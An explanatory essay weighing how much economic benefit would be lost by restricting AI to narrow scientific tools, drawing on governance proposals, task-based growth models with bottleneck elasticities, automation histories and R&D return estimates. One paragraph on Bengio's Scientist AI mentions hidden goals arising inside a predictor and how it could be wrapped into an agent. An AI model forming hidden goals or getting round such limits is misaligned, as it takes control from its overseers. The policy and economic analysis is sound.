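# How much benefit is lost by confining advanced AI to narrow scientific tools

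## What would confinement to narrow scientific tools allow and forbid?

Several proposals for reducing the dangers of advanced AI would restrict the kinds of systems people may build, while keeping AI available for science and medicine. Their supporters expect to keep most of AI's benefits. Whether they are right depends on how much of AI's value comes from tools that help researchers, and how much would come only from systems that do most of the work themselves.

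Two ways of looking for a drug show the difference between what confinement would allow and what it would forbid. In the first, a biologist gives a protein's amino-acid sequence to AlphaFold 2, a program that Google DeepMind released in 2021, which predicts the protein's shape. This prediction problem had defeated computational biologists for decades, according to Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding*. People still choose the target, make the compounds, run the tests and decide when to give up. In the second, a company hands the whole drug programme to an AI agent, which picks the target, designs compounds, books laboratory time, reads the results, drafts the trial protocol and changes course when a compound fails. Parts of this already exist. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes Co-Scientist, a system that takes a goal from a scientist, breaks it into steps,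 runs several subagents in parallel and corrects errors as it goes. Agents of this type can also write code to operate robots.

Confinement is a rule or agreement that permits narrow scientific tools and forbids general agents. A narrow scientific tool, such as AlphaFold 2, is an AI system for a bounded research task. People direct it and act on its output. A general agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a wide range of work with little human direction, and the imagined drug developer is close to being one.

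### Breadth, autonomy and capability

The two examples differ in breadth, autonomy and capability all at once, which makes the line between them look clearer than it is. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can do, autonomy is how much it does without a person deciding, and capability is how well it performs compared with people. A system can have a lot of one and very little of the others, so a rule has to specify which of them it limits.

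Anthony Aguirre, a physics professor who works with the Future of Life Institute, bases his whole proposal on this point. In *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), he argues that the gravest risk comes from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, and that systems lacking one of the three are much easier to manage. The table shows roughly where some systems fall on the three properties. Co-Scientist's placing is based on its developer's description.

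| System | Breadth | Autonomy | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | One scientific task | None; a person acts on the prediction | Very high at that task |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | One game | Chooses moves and nothing else | Above the best people |
| Auction bidding bot | One task | High | Low |
| Self-driving car | One activity | High | High at driving only |
| Small language model | Wide | Low | Low |
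| Co-Scientist | Wide within research | Plans and runs its own steps toward a goal that a person sets | High in research |
| "Full" AGI in Aguirre's sense | Nearly all intellectual work | High | At or above top experts |

Autonomy is the hardest of these to define. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Hugging Face propose a scale with five levels. At the first, the model produces text that has no effect on what the surrounding program does next. At the second, it chooses between paths that a programmer wrote. At the third, it also chooses which function to run and with what inputs, and at the fourth, it also chooses whether to continue and what to do next. At the fifth, it writes and runs new code. They object to the fifth level when the code goes beyond limits set in advance, and they think systems that leave people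 some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

A science agent that writes code for laboratory robots may sit near the top of this scale, although its work is purely scientific. A rule against autonomy could therefore forbid an agent that a rule against breadth might allow. Limiting AI to science is a different restriction from forbidding it to act on its own, and people who favour confinement do not always say which they mean.

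### What the main proposals permit

Aguirre proposes a cap on computation and stricter liability for developers. The cap is aimed mainly at superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It would start at 10^27 FLOP (single arithmetic operations) for all the computation behind a model's output, with a speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. For comparison, he estimates that training models such as GPT-4 takes roughly 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. Developers would face strict liability for systems that combine high autonomy, breadth and capability, so victims would not need to prove fault. Victims could also recover the full sum from any one of the responsible parties. Ordinary liability would apply to systems that lack one of these properties or keep it within guaranteed limits. Aguirre expects most companies to hold off building full AGI until they can make it trustworthy.

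*Keep the Future Human* would still allow many uses of AI outside research. Its examples of systems outside the enhanced liability include self-driving cars, limited personal assistants, and highly capable general systems that answer questions but do not act. It also lists coding assistants among the tools it supports. Its ninth chapter, *Engineering the future*, adds general systems at human but not superhuman level, and predicts that even under the proposed rules "huge labor displacement is still probable" over a period of years. A good part of AI's effect on offices, transport and software would therefore go ahead. The plan must lose less benefit than a rule that allowed AI only in research, so an estimate of the loss under one should not be used for the other.

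He is optimistic about the size of the loss, writing that society "may lose surprisingly little", because narrow systems already beat people at many particular tasks, current general systems have uses nobody has yet explored, and biologists and physicists with better tools can do the work a million artificial experts would do. These points are reasonable, but he gives no numbers and does not ask what would hold the biologists back once they had the tools. He concedes that cures for diseases would take longer, which he calls "a real cost", but argues that people can wait. If some great benefit does need AGI, he says, a later generation can build it when it is safe, and almost everyone will still enjoy the result.

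The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that studies emerging technology, has described a similar future in more detail in *AI Pathways*, which Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote after interviewing researchers and technologists. In its "Tool AI" scenario, which runs to 2035, society scales up controllable systems, "often narrow in scope", instead of agents. The institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* presents the scenario as a starting point for criticism, without predicting or endorsing it, so it has no legal boundary of the kind Aguirre draws. The scenario also extends beyond science. A reader's comment on the launch announcement quotes a passage in which public funds own shares in fleets of robots and automated factories and pay the dividends to citizens. Automated factories would loosen one of the limits that would hold back a world with only research tools.

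The same reader also quotes the scenario report as saying that nearly every expert the project interviewed preferred the Tool AI future, "at least for the near term". Someone on the project's side replied that people mostly saw it as an interim arrangement and might have reacted very differently to one that was "locked in forever". The experts' support is therefore good evidence for a delay but weak evidence for a permanent ban.

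Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern machine learning, would instead limit an AI system's goals and its ability to act. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) divide agency into intelligence, affordances (the ability to act in the world) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). They claim that an AI system needs all three to cause most of the loss-of-control dangers. Their "Scientist AI" keeps the intelligence but has no goals, and its only act is to output a probability. One component, the world model, generates causal theories that would explain the observed data. The other, an inference machine, estimates the probability that a proposed answer to a question is true, averaging over the theories and giving more weight to those that are simple and fit the data. Each query has one correct probability, given the theories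 and the data, so in principle the system cannot choose an answer for its effect on people.

They want researchers to use the Scientist AI to generate hypotheses and design experiments, and they argue that neither job requires an agent. They also allow that narrow agents, such as one that drives a car or runs a drug-discovery robot, "might be operated safely" if their limits make the risk small enough. The Scientist AI itself is meant to be general rather than narrow, able to assess any answer to any question. It could not run a company's accounts department as an agent, but it could advise the people who work there as readily as it advises a chemist. Confinement to narrow scientific tools would exclude it, or at least most of its intended uses.

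The system is also still mostly a plan. The 2025 paper says that researchers had tried the underlying inference methods only on short theories in particular domains. In July 2026 LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded to build the system, released a formal safety argument, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026). Its guarantees concern hidden goals arising inside the predictor. They do not stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent, for instance by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says that the argument also leaves out deliberate misuse and honest mistakes, among other things, and that LawZero is currently researching agentic extensions. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, from November 2026, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products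 in 2027, and that the system will first be used to check the actions of other AI systems. The version that speeds up science comes later, so nobody can yet measure what it would contribute.

Two proposals from 2026 would ban superintelligence by law or treaty. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads toward superintelligence. The agreement would keep current, safe applications available and exempt application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the agreement does not exist yet.

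The American bill, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, is blunter. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported at the time that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. According to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the ban covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that developers could easily modify to do so. Matching people is a much lower bar than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A general agent that could do most human work would probably meet it, but a protein-structure predictor would not, because its range is so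 small. However, the summary contains no explicit exemption for narrow AI, and the effect of the temporary pause on scientific models would depend on what the final text counted as advanced.

Strict confinement would forbid more than any of these plans, none of which limits AI to scientific work. It would also rule out general assistants that already exist, so it should normally lose more of AI's benefits. The exception would be a plan with a computation cap low enough to restrict large scientific models. Aguirre thinks today's narrow systems fall well below his cap.

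### What counts as the cost

The benefit lost through confinement is welfare with general agents that work safely minus welfare with narrow tools alone, before adjusting for risk. Welfare includes health and free time as well as income. The narrow-tools case assumes that the tools keep improving, because comparing general agents with today's world would credit them with benefits that better tools would have brought anyway.

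The loss can take four forms, which behave differently over time. The simplest is lost output. Suppose agents would raise a country's yearly production by 10%, and tools would raise it by 4%. With only tools, the country forgoes the same six percentage points of production each year, and the gap does not widen.

The loss from slower growth widens over time. If, for illustration, incomes rose by 3% a year with agents and 2% with tools alone, people with only tools would be about 1% poorer after one year and about 25% poorer after thirty. Much of the disagreement about how much benefit confinement would lose comes from whether people expect agents to raise the level of output once or to raise its growth rate. People who differ on this may agree about the first few years, but their estimates will be far apart within a generation.

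Delayed health gains need to be considered separately because they come too late for people who die during the delay. If a drug that would prevent 100,000 deaths a year arrives eight years late, 800,000 people die who would otherwise have lived longer. National accounts mostly miss this loss because they record what a country spends on medical care, not the years of life it gains. The loss also weakens Aguirre's argument for waiting, since "almost everyone" may eventually get the benefits, but people who die of illness in the meantime will not.

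If the rule is never lifted, whatever narrow tools could never deliver is lost permanently. A rule with an end date would sacrifice much less. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. With the growth rates above, fourteen years of waiting would leave incomes about 13% lower than they would have been. If growth then rose to 3%, the gap would stay at 13% instead of widening. A pause and a permanent ban can therefore forbid the same systems and still differ enormously in how much benefit they give up. A pause could also turn into a ban because no government wants to be the one that ends it.

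The definition assumes that the agents work safely, to avoid counting the risk of catastrophe twice. An analyst would count it twice by lowering the value of agents to reflect the risk and then weighing that lower value against the same risk. Keeping the two separate also lets people who disagree about the risk agree on the size of the benefit. The assumption has to cover the tools as well, since Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could use even a system without goals to design a biological weapon. But it should not exclude every harm that agents might cause. If safe and obedient agents put millions of people out of work, the harm to those people should count in welfare with agents.

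### The economic vocabulary

Economists who try to estimate these losses often use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. If four bakers with one oven make 400 loaves a day, and a better order of work lets them make 440 with the same oven, their TFP has risen by 10%. TFP is the usual measure of technology for a whole economy, but it is an indirect one. Economists work out how much of the growth in output comes from extra labour and equipment, and attribute the rest to TFP. Scientific tools would raise living standards largely by raising TFP through new products and methods. General agents could do that too, and could also add to the supply of labour.

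Now someone gives the bakers a machine that mixes unlimited dough for free. If the oven was already full, they still sell 440 loaves. Dough and oven time are complementary inputs, meaning each is worth more when the other is plentiful. The free dough makes a second oven very valuable and a second mixing machine worthless. The oven is the bottleneck, the scarce input that limits output no matter how abundant the others become.

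The elasticity of substitution, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Formally, it is the percentage change in the ratio in which a producer uses two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. Flour from one mill replaces flour from another almost perfectly, so σ between them is very high, but dough can hardly replace oven time, so σ between those is close to zero. When σ is below 1, a scarce input limits output no matter how much of the other input there is, a limit that disappears when σ is above 1. σ can also change over time. A bakery can do little about a shortage of oven time this week, but within a year it might rebuild its kitchen around a different method.

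Hypotheses are much easier to test in some fields than in others. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that in mathematics and program search a computer can easily check a candidate solution. Programs can therefore try a huge number of candidates, which has tightened the known limits on some decades-old unsolved problems. In biomedicine, each test is slow and expensive, and gives researchers only part of the information they want. A narrow tool that proposes better compounds may still save many wasted tests, but it cannot build another laboratory or run a trial. General agents might do some of that work, and the argument that confinement would lose a great deal of benefit relies heavily on their being able to.

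## Why can one scarce input limit the value of abundant AI?

Economists apply the reasoning from the free-dough bakery example to a whole economy. They divide production into tasks, such as designing compounds, testing them, driving and nursing, and assume that plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) applies this kind of model to AI, treating it as the latest stage in at least 200 years of automation.

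### Output from many tasks

The model needs two equations. One combines the tasks into total output, Y:

Y = [a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …]^(σ/(σ−1))

Y₁ is the quantity of task 1, a₁ is its weight, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, here below 1. The other equation gives the quantity of each task:

Yᵢ = (machine productivity × machines) + (human productivity × people)

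The productivity of people and machines varies by task. Machines can fully replace people within a task, so a firm uses whichever costs less. A task is automated when the firm switches from people to machines. It is much harder to replace one task with another, because the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1.

The first equation is easiest to follow at σ = 0.5, where it becomes 1/Y = a₁/Y₁ + a₂/Y₂ + …. Suppose a laboratory has two tasks of equal weight, design and testing, and does 100 units of each, so output is also 100. If AI makes design ten times as productive, 1/Y becomes 0.5/1,000 + 0.5/100, and output rises to 182. If AI makes design infinitely productive, the design term drops to zero and output rises to 200. The tenfold improvement therefore provides 82 of the possible 100 units of gain, and output cannot exceed 200 while testing stays at 100. If σ were above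 1, the exponents would be positive, and output would grow without limit as design became more productive.

### What free tasks are worth

The height of the ceiling depends on how much of total income the free tasks earned before they became free. Call that share s. At σ = 0.5, a task's share of income is its term in the sum divided by the whole sum, so removing the task's term leaves 1 − s of the original 1/Y. Output therefore rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). The same steps for any σ below 1 give

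gain = (1 − s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

if the quantities of all the other tasks stay the same.

They may not stay the same, because the designers now have nothing to do. If they earned the same as everyone else, a share s of income means a share s of the workforce, and moving them to the remaining tasks raises the inputs there by another factor of 1/(1 − s). The gain becomes

gain = (1 − s)^(−1/(1−σ))

In the laboratory, s is a half. Output doubles if the designers go home, and quadruples if they all become testers.

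The table applies both formulas to a small share of income, 2%, and a very large one, 60%, which is close to the total share that workers now earn.

| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of income, other tasks unchanged | +0.9% | +2.0% | +4.8% |
| 2% of income, freed inputs move | +2.9% | +4.1% | +7.0% |
| 60% of income, other tasks unchanged | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 8.5 times |
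| 60% of income, freed inputs move | 3.7 times | 6.25 times | 21 times |

The rows in which inputs move give upper limits, because they assume that a displaced accountant is as good at nursing or laboratory work as the people already doing it. That might be roughly true after a generation of retraining, but not within a year. It is also unclear where people would go if machines had taken over nearly all their work.

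Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply the formula with other tasks unchanged to the tasks that software does today, which earn about 2% of American GDP. If software became infinitely good at them, GDP would rise by about 2% at σ = 0.5, and by less at 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3. This calculation leaves the displaced office workers idle. If they could all move to the remaining tasks, the other formula gives a gain of 78%.

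The software example covers only the tasks that software already does, so it isn't a forecast of what AI can add. An AI agent is also software, but it could take over tasks that people do now, which are in the other 98% of GDP. A narrow tool that keeps improving at one job is like the infinite software in the example, and the value it adds soon reaches a limit.

### How low is σ?

The answer depends heavily on which column of the table is right. Jones and Tonetti take their 0.3 from research on how easily firms replace labour with capital. A meta-analysis by Sebastian Gechert and colleagues puts this elasticity at about 0.3, Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that all of these figures are upper limits on σ between tasks, because they include the extra flexibility firms gain by automating new tasks. If so, 0.7 is the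 highest value of σ consistent with these estimates.

Computers provide a different kind of evidence. As something gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and σ determines whether total spending on it rises or falls. Computing has become cheaper faster than almost anything else in history. Yet computers' share of income in American private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. We would expect this if σ were below 1, but it doesn't show how far below.

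Jones makes the point for a wider audience in the essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). A desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such tasks weak links. He has since gained a financial interest in the subject. According to a note with the Chinese translation, *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), Anthropic approached him once the essay was in proof, and it has paid him since 30 June, while he is on leave from Stanford.

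None of these estimates comes from a laboratory, where σ between thinking and experiments could be higher or lower than it is across the economy.

### Automation since 1950

Most of Jones and Tonetti's paper is about the past. They want to know how much of America's growth came from machines taking over tasks, and they get to it through this equation:

TFP growth = baseline growth + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

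Baseline growth is the rate at which people get better at given tasks, plus any other source of TFP growth, such as better products. The second term is the boost from using machines, which improve faster than people do. Capital's share of income measures how much of production gets that boost.

In official statistics, TFP growth in private business averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 35%. Nobody records how fast people and machines improve at particular tasks, so Jones and Tonetti estimate these rates indirectly. They calculate that labour's effective productivity grew by 2.3% a year, partly because automation let workers concentrate on fewer tasks. If machines take over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, then at σ = 0.3 this concentration contributes 1.7/(1 − 0.3), or 2.4 percentage points, slightly more than the total growth. Baseline growth was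 therefore at most −0.1% a year, and machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people. Both bounds assume that firms tend to automate tasks with higher than average labour costs.

The 1.7% figure comes from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti used after considering hiring research assistants to study the history of each industry. The tool first listed at least a hundred essential tasks for each sector that people could in principle do and that existed both in 1950 and today. It then estimated how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the average estimate rises from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023.

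Jones and Tonetti call this step "heroic", and their results depend heavily on it. When they halve ChatGPT's automation rate, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. Automation might then explain hardly any growth. They plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary, which seems essential.

Their best-known result is a counterfactual in which firms stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have added very little, just as further improvements in design add little once a laboratory has more designs than it can test. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage point a year lower,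 a loss of at least 87%, which over 73 years would have left productivity at about half its actual level.

The share lost varies with the sector and with σ. A freeze in 1987 would have removed 57% of later TFP growth in motor vehicles, 50% in retail and 20% in computers. In computers, baseline growth may have supplied as much as 9.0 of the 12.8 percentage points of yearly TFP growth. For private business, the loss is 57% at σ = 0.1 and 134% at σ = 0.5. A loss above 100% means that productivity would have fallen for seven decades even though machines kept improving. That is hard to believe, which suggests that σ = 0.5 and ChatGPT's automation rate cannot both be right.

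### How far the freeze resembles confinement

The freeze is far more severe than confinement, so we can't conclude that confinement would eliminate 87% of future growth. The freeze stops every kind of new automation, so no firm after 1950 gives bookkeeping to a computer or welding to a robot unless a machine already did that job. Confinement would forbid only general agents. Firms could still buy better industrial robots and write ordinary software, and under plans such as Aguirre's they could also use self-driving cars and coding assistants. Narrow scientific tools would also automate some research tasks.

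The freeze also lasts 73 years, and much of the damage comes late because capital's share of income takes time to fall. A ten-year pause would do much less damage. However, Jones and Tonetti assume that machines would have improved just as quickly during the freeze. But companies would have had less reason to improve machines they could not put to new uses, so in this respect the exercise may understate the loss.

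The reason for the loss does carry over. Improving at a fixed set of tasks brings diminishing returns, and long-run growth has depended on machines becoming able to do new tasks. Confinement would forgo much of the benefit if general agents were the main way to automate the tasks that people still do, but fairly little if ordinary automation would get to most of them anyway.

### Two simulations of the future

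To make projections, Jones and Tonetti add an idea production function, an equation that relates research effort and existing knowledge to technological growth. New ideas make machines much more productive and people slightly more productive. As machines improve, firms automate more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. Ideas also get harder to find as knowledge grows. When existing knowledge doubles, the same amount of research adds only a quarter as much to it.

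In the first simulation, AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, with machines improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0% to only 2.5% a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13% richer than if growth had never accelerated. The other simulation applies the history of the computer industry to the whole economy, so machines improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite around 2060. Infinite income is a sign that the equations have stopped describing anything real, but the result means that very fast growth is possible in a model with strong bottlenecks. Reaching infinite income still takes 40 years, even though this economy starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2%, about double the actual American average.

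Each simulation has a version in which machines can never do the last 3% of tasks. Growth then eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, whose standard example was the string quartet. A quartet needs as many players and minutes as it did in Beethoven's time, so its cost rises relative to that of factory goods. As automated goods get cheaper, a growing share of spending goes to the tasks that have not improved, and these limit the growth of the whole economy. In the first simulation, though, keeping the last 3% of tasks for people makes no visible difference for 75 years. Whether some work will always need people is therefore a poor guide to how much benefit confinement would lose over the next few decades.

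Most of the difference between the two simulations comes down to one number, which is roughly

(human improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / initial growth of output

Growth accelerates without limit if this number is above 1. In the first simulation it is (0.5 + 1.7/0.7)/3, or just under 1. In the second it is (0.5 + 4/0.7)/3, or about 2. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 in the first simulation, with the same automation rate, would increase the number to about 1.3, so that simulation's slow growth depends heavily on the choice of σ.

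The two simulations show how far apart estimates of the loss could be, although neither represents confinement. Jones and Tonetti assume that research uses the same mix of tasks as the rest of the economy, so AI in their model cannot speed up research without also speeding up production. By 2040, income per person is about 3% above its old trend in the first simulation and about 2.4 times its old trend in the second. Someone who expects general agents to continue the historical pattern will therefore expect little loss from forbidding them for a long time, while someone who expects them to make the whole economy behave like the computer industry will expect an enormous loss within fifteen years.

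These estimates have changed considerably and may change again. In Jones and Tonetti's January 2026 draft, the lead of machines over people was at least 5 points a year across sectors, but by the end of March it was 3 points. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a February summary from Princeton's online seminar series, gave automation's share of past growth as "around half". The figures of 87%, 2.5% and 2060 all come from the 29 March draft. In slides from May, Jones raised the 2060 gain in the slow simulation from 13% to 15%, and growth in the fast one reached 13% in 2040. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the newest version, Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI*, on 23 November. Accounts of the later work suggest that it uses a σ of 0.2 instead of 0.3. If nothing else changed, the loss from the freeze would be between 57% and 87%.

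### Are the bottlenecks too strong and the automation too slow?

Critics mostly accept the model's algebra but dispute what goes into it. Dominic Coey, in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), observes that nothing in the model is particularly about AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised its building blocks ten years ago. Coey was writing about an earlier draft, but the objections also apply to the March draft.

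The bottleneck may be weaker than Jones and Tonetti's model implies, most importantly because research effort can shift toward it. Their model has a single stock of ideas that improves machines at every task together. In practice, a company that makes everything cheaply except one component has a strong incentive to work on that component. If it succeeds, the bottleneck loosens, and over a decade or two the economy behaves as though σ were higher. Coey also proposes adding digital workers to the model, which companies can multiply through investment, whereas the human workforce grows slowly. People may also do the bottleneck tasks with machines, so that better machines make the remaining workers more productive. Finally, estimates from the last 40 years may not hold if AI changes how research works, for example by making it easier for scientists to find and combine earlier results.

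The Bayesian Investor blog focuses more on speed. Its author expects robots to match a typical person at general physical labour around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, more than double Jones's fast scenario. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that apply what they learn from one task to another. The blog's author notes that the length of tasks AI can complete is steadily increasing, and argues that the same will happen with physical work. The author also argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, without claiming that σ = 0.2 is the wrong value.

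The scarce input need not be a person, so that last claim is wrong, or at least too strong. If robots did all the work and electricity were short, output would depend on electricity as the formulas describe. The blog itself expects limits of this kind after 2030. Output would still have a ceiling, though it might be much higher than today's, since people can build power stations faster than they can raise and train more people.

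Coey's point about directed research is better, but companies have always had good reasons to work on their bottlenecks. Over the last 150 years, American income per person still grew at a steady 2% a year, even with the arrival of electricity, engines and semiconductors. For growth to take off now, AI would have to make companies more successful at removing bottlenecks than they were in the past. Physical tasks have been hard to automate so far. Jones's example is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years since the American defence research agency DARPA held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles.

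Researchers also disagree about how much fast progress in AI would raise economic growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) accept that an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but they think growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They consider 4% to 5% a more reasonable baseline, which would still be at least double the historical rate and well above Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation. By contrast, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which growth explodes within six years if software research is fully automated and 5% of research in other fields is automated. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

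Of Jones and Tonetti's two main inputs, the pace of automation is less well supported than a σ below 1. It rests on a chatbot's estimates of the past, and continuing at 1.7% a year looks too slow for office work if AI agents keep improving as they have. If σ is higher than assumed, confinement loses more of AI's benefit, because weaker bottlenecks help general agents much more than narrow tools. In the table, raising σ from 0.5 to 0.7 with other tasks unchanged adds about three percentage points to the gain from freeing 2% of income, but adds six times the original output to the gain from freeing 60%.

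### Small gains from narrow tools, late gains from agents

If a tool makes one research task free, the direct gain to output depends on the task's share of income, which is tiny for something like protein-structure prediction. The tool could still matter far more through the discoveries it leads to, because a new drug or material raises productivity well outside the laboratory. But turning better predictions into products still requires the same laboratories, trials and factories as before, and their capacity limits how many discoveries reach people.

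Output rises more than proportionally with the share of income freed, because each further task automated removes a limit on the value of those already automated. At σ = 0.5 with other tasks unchanged, freeing 30% of income raises output 1.4 times, freeing 60% raises it 2.5 times and freeing 90% raises it 10 times. This is the main economic argument for general agents, but in the formula thirty narrow tools that each free 2% of income raise output exactly as much as one agent that frees 60%. A plan that permits narrow AI throughout the economy could therefore keep a large part of the gain, provided that companies find it worthwhile to build a separate tool for each job. Agents would have the advantage in the many small and irregular tasks for which nobody would build a tool. A rule that allowed AI only in science would give up nearly all of the gain.

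The same bottlenecks hold back general agents. An agent that does all of a company's office work still has to wait for deliveries, inspections and building permits. While people remain essential to many tasks, making the other tasks free brings only moderate gains. The largest gains come when the last few bottlenecks are removed, which takes many decades in the slow simulation. In that case, a ten-year ban on general agents might cost only a few percent of income, but a permanent ban could cost a later generation most of its income. If automation moves at the speed of the computer industry, even the ten-year ban is expensive.

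AI can cause serious harm before every bottleneck to its benefits is removed. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, reports a calculation from Jones and Tonetti's November work. A tenfold rise in productivity at tasks worth 1% of GDP increases output by less than 1%, but a tenfold fall at the same tasks initially cuts output by 68%. The task equation gives the 68% fall at σ = 0.2 and a fall of only about 8% at σ = 0.5, but in both cases the damage is many times the gain. Jones concludes that weak links delay AI's benefits and may bring its dangers forward, since someone who breaks a single link can stop the whole chain. This gives some support to a temporary ban on general agents. However, his example is a criminal who uses an AI system with superhuman skill at software engineering to break into the financial system or a virology laboratory. Such a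 system could be quite narrow, and some of the plans for confinement would allow it.

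## How much could AI add if it speeded up only research?

The United States spends about 2.7% of its GDP on research and development (R&D). If research were an ordinary task, the bottleneck formula would imply that making it free raises output by about 3%, at σ = 0.5 and with other tasks unchanged. But this leaves out most of the value of research. Unlike an hour of bookkeeping, a discovery can raise productivity in every firm that learns of it, and can keep doing so long after the research is finished.

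### A cost paid once

*A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) gives calculus as an example of an invention whose benefits last. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Jones who writes about weak links.) Mathematicians invented calculus in the 17th century, and people have used it ever since without having to pay for its invention again. Even an invention that becomes obsolete has a lasting benefit, because its replacement starts from the level of productivity that the old one had reached.

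To put a value on this, they imagine a country that stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. The country saves a year of R&D spending, but it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so it is poorer in every future year by one year's growth. The benefit of each dollar of R&D is then

(growth of income per person / discount rate) / R&D's share of GDP

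With growth of 1.8%, a discount rate of 5% and an R&D share of 2.7%, the answer is $13.3 for every dollar spent.

This estimate could be too high for several reasons. If discoveries take 20 years to pay off, an assumption Jones and Summers consider very conservative, the return falls to $4.9. New ideas often need new machines, and counting that investment lowers the return to between $4.0 and $8.9, depending on how much of it is included. Some productivity growth also comes from workers getting better at their jobs without any research. Even so, it is hard to get the return close to one dollar.

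However, the figure is an average over all research, and AI would add to the research people already do. The added research may be worth less than the average, since some of it would only bring forward discoveries people would have made anyway.

Evidence from government budgets also points to high returns. In *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, revised December 2025), Fieldhouse and Mertens examined every major postwar change in the research budgets of five American federal agencies. They selected the changes that were not responses to the state of the economy and tracked productivity for up to 15 years afterwards. When a change in civilian budgets raised the government's stock of R&D by 1%, business TFP eventually rose by about 0.2%. They estimated the yearly return on civilian research at 140% to 210%, but found no clear effect from military research. The gains became statistically clear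 only after 8 to 15 years, so even a very good scientific tool might do little for national output in its first decade.

### The case for broad automation

Research can earn a high return on each dollar without being the largest source of growth, because little is spent on it. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue this in *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published by the research group Epoch AI in 2025. They start with official estimates that private R&D added about 0.2 percentage points a year to American TFP growth between 1988 and 2022. They then add 0.2 points for public R&D, using an earlier version of Fieldhouse and Mertens's work. The total of 0.4 points is half of all TFP growth in the period, but only about 20% of the growth in labour productivity, or output per hour, which rose by 1.9% a year. About half of the growth in labour productivity came from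 capital deepening, or giving each worker more equipment. The rest came from such things as better management and firms copying each other's methods.

Newer data hardly change the starting figures. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), TFP grew by 0.9% a year from 1987 to 2025 and labour productivity by 2.0%, and R&D still contributes 0.2 percentage points to TFP growth. Fieldhouse and Mertens now attribute a fifth of TFP growth to government research, down from a quarter in their December 2023 version.

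But the sum leaves out what firms gain from their own research. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector* explains that the official 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the benefits that one firm's research brings to other firms. The firm's own gains appear elsewhere in the accounts, as a return on capital, and come to roughly another 0.1 points. Including them would bring the total to about 0.5 points, or a quarter of labour productivity growth.

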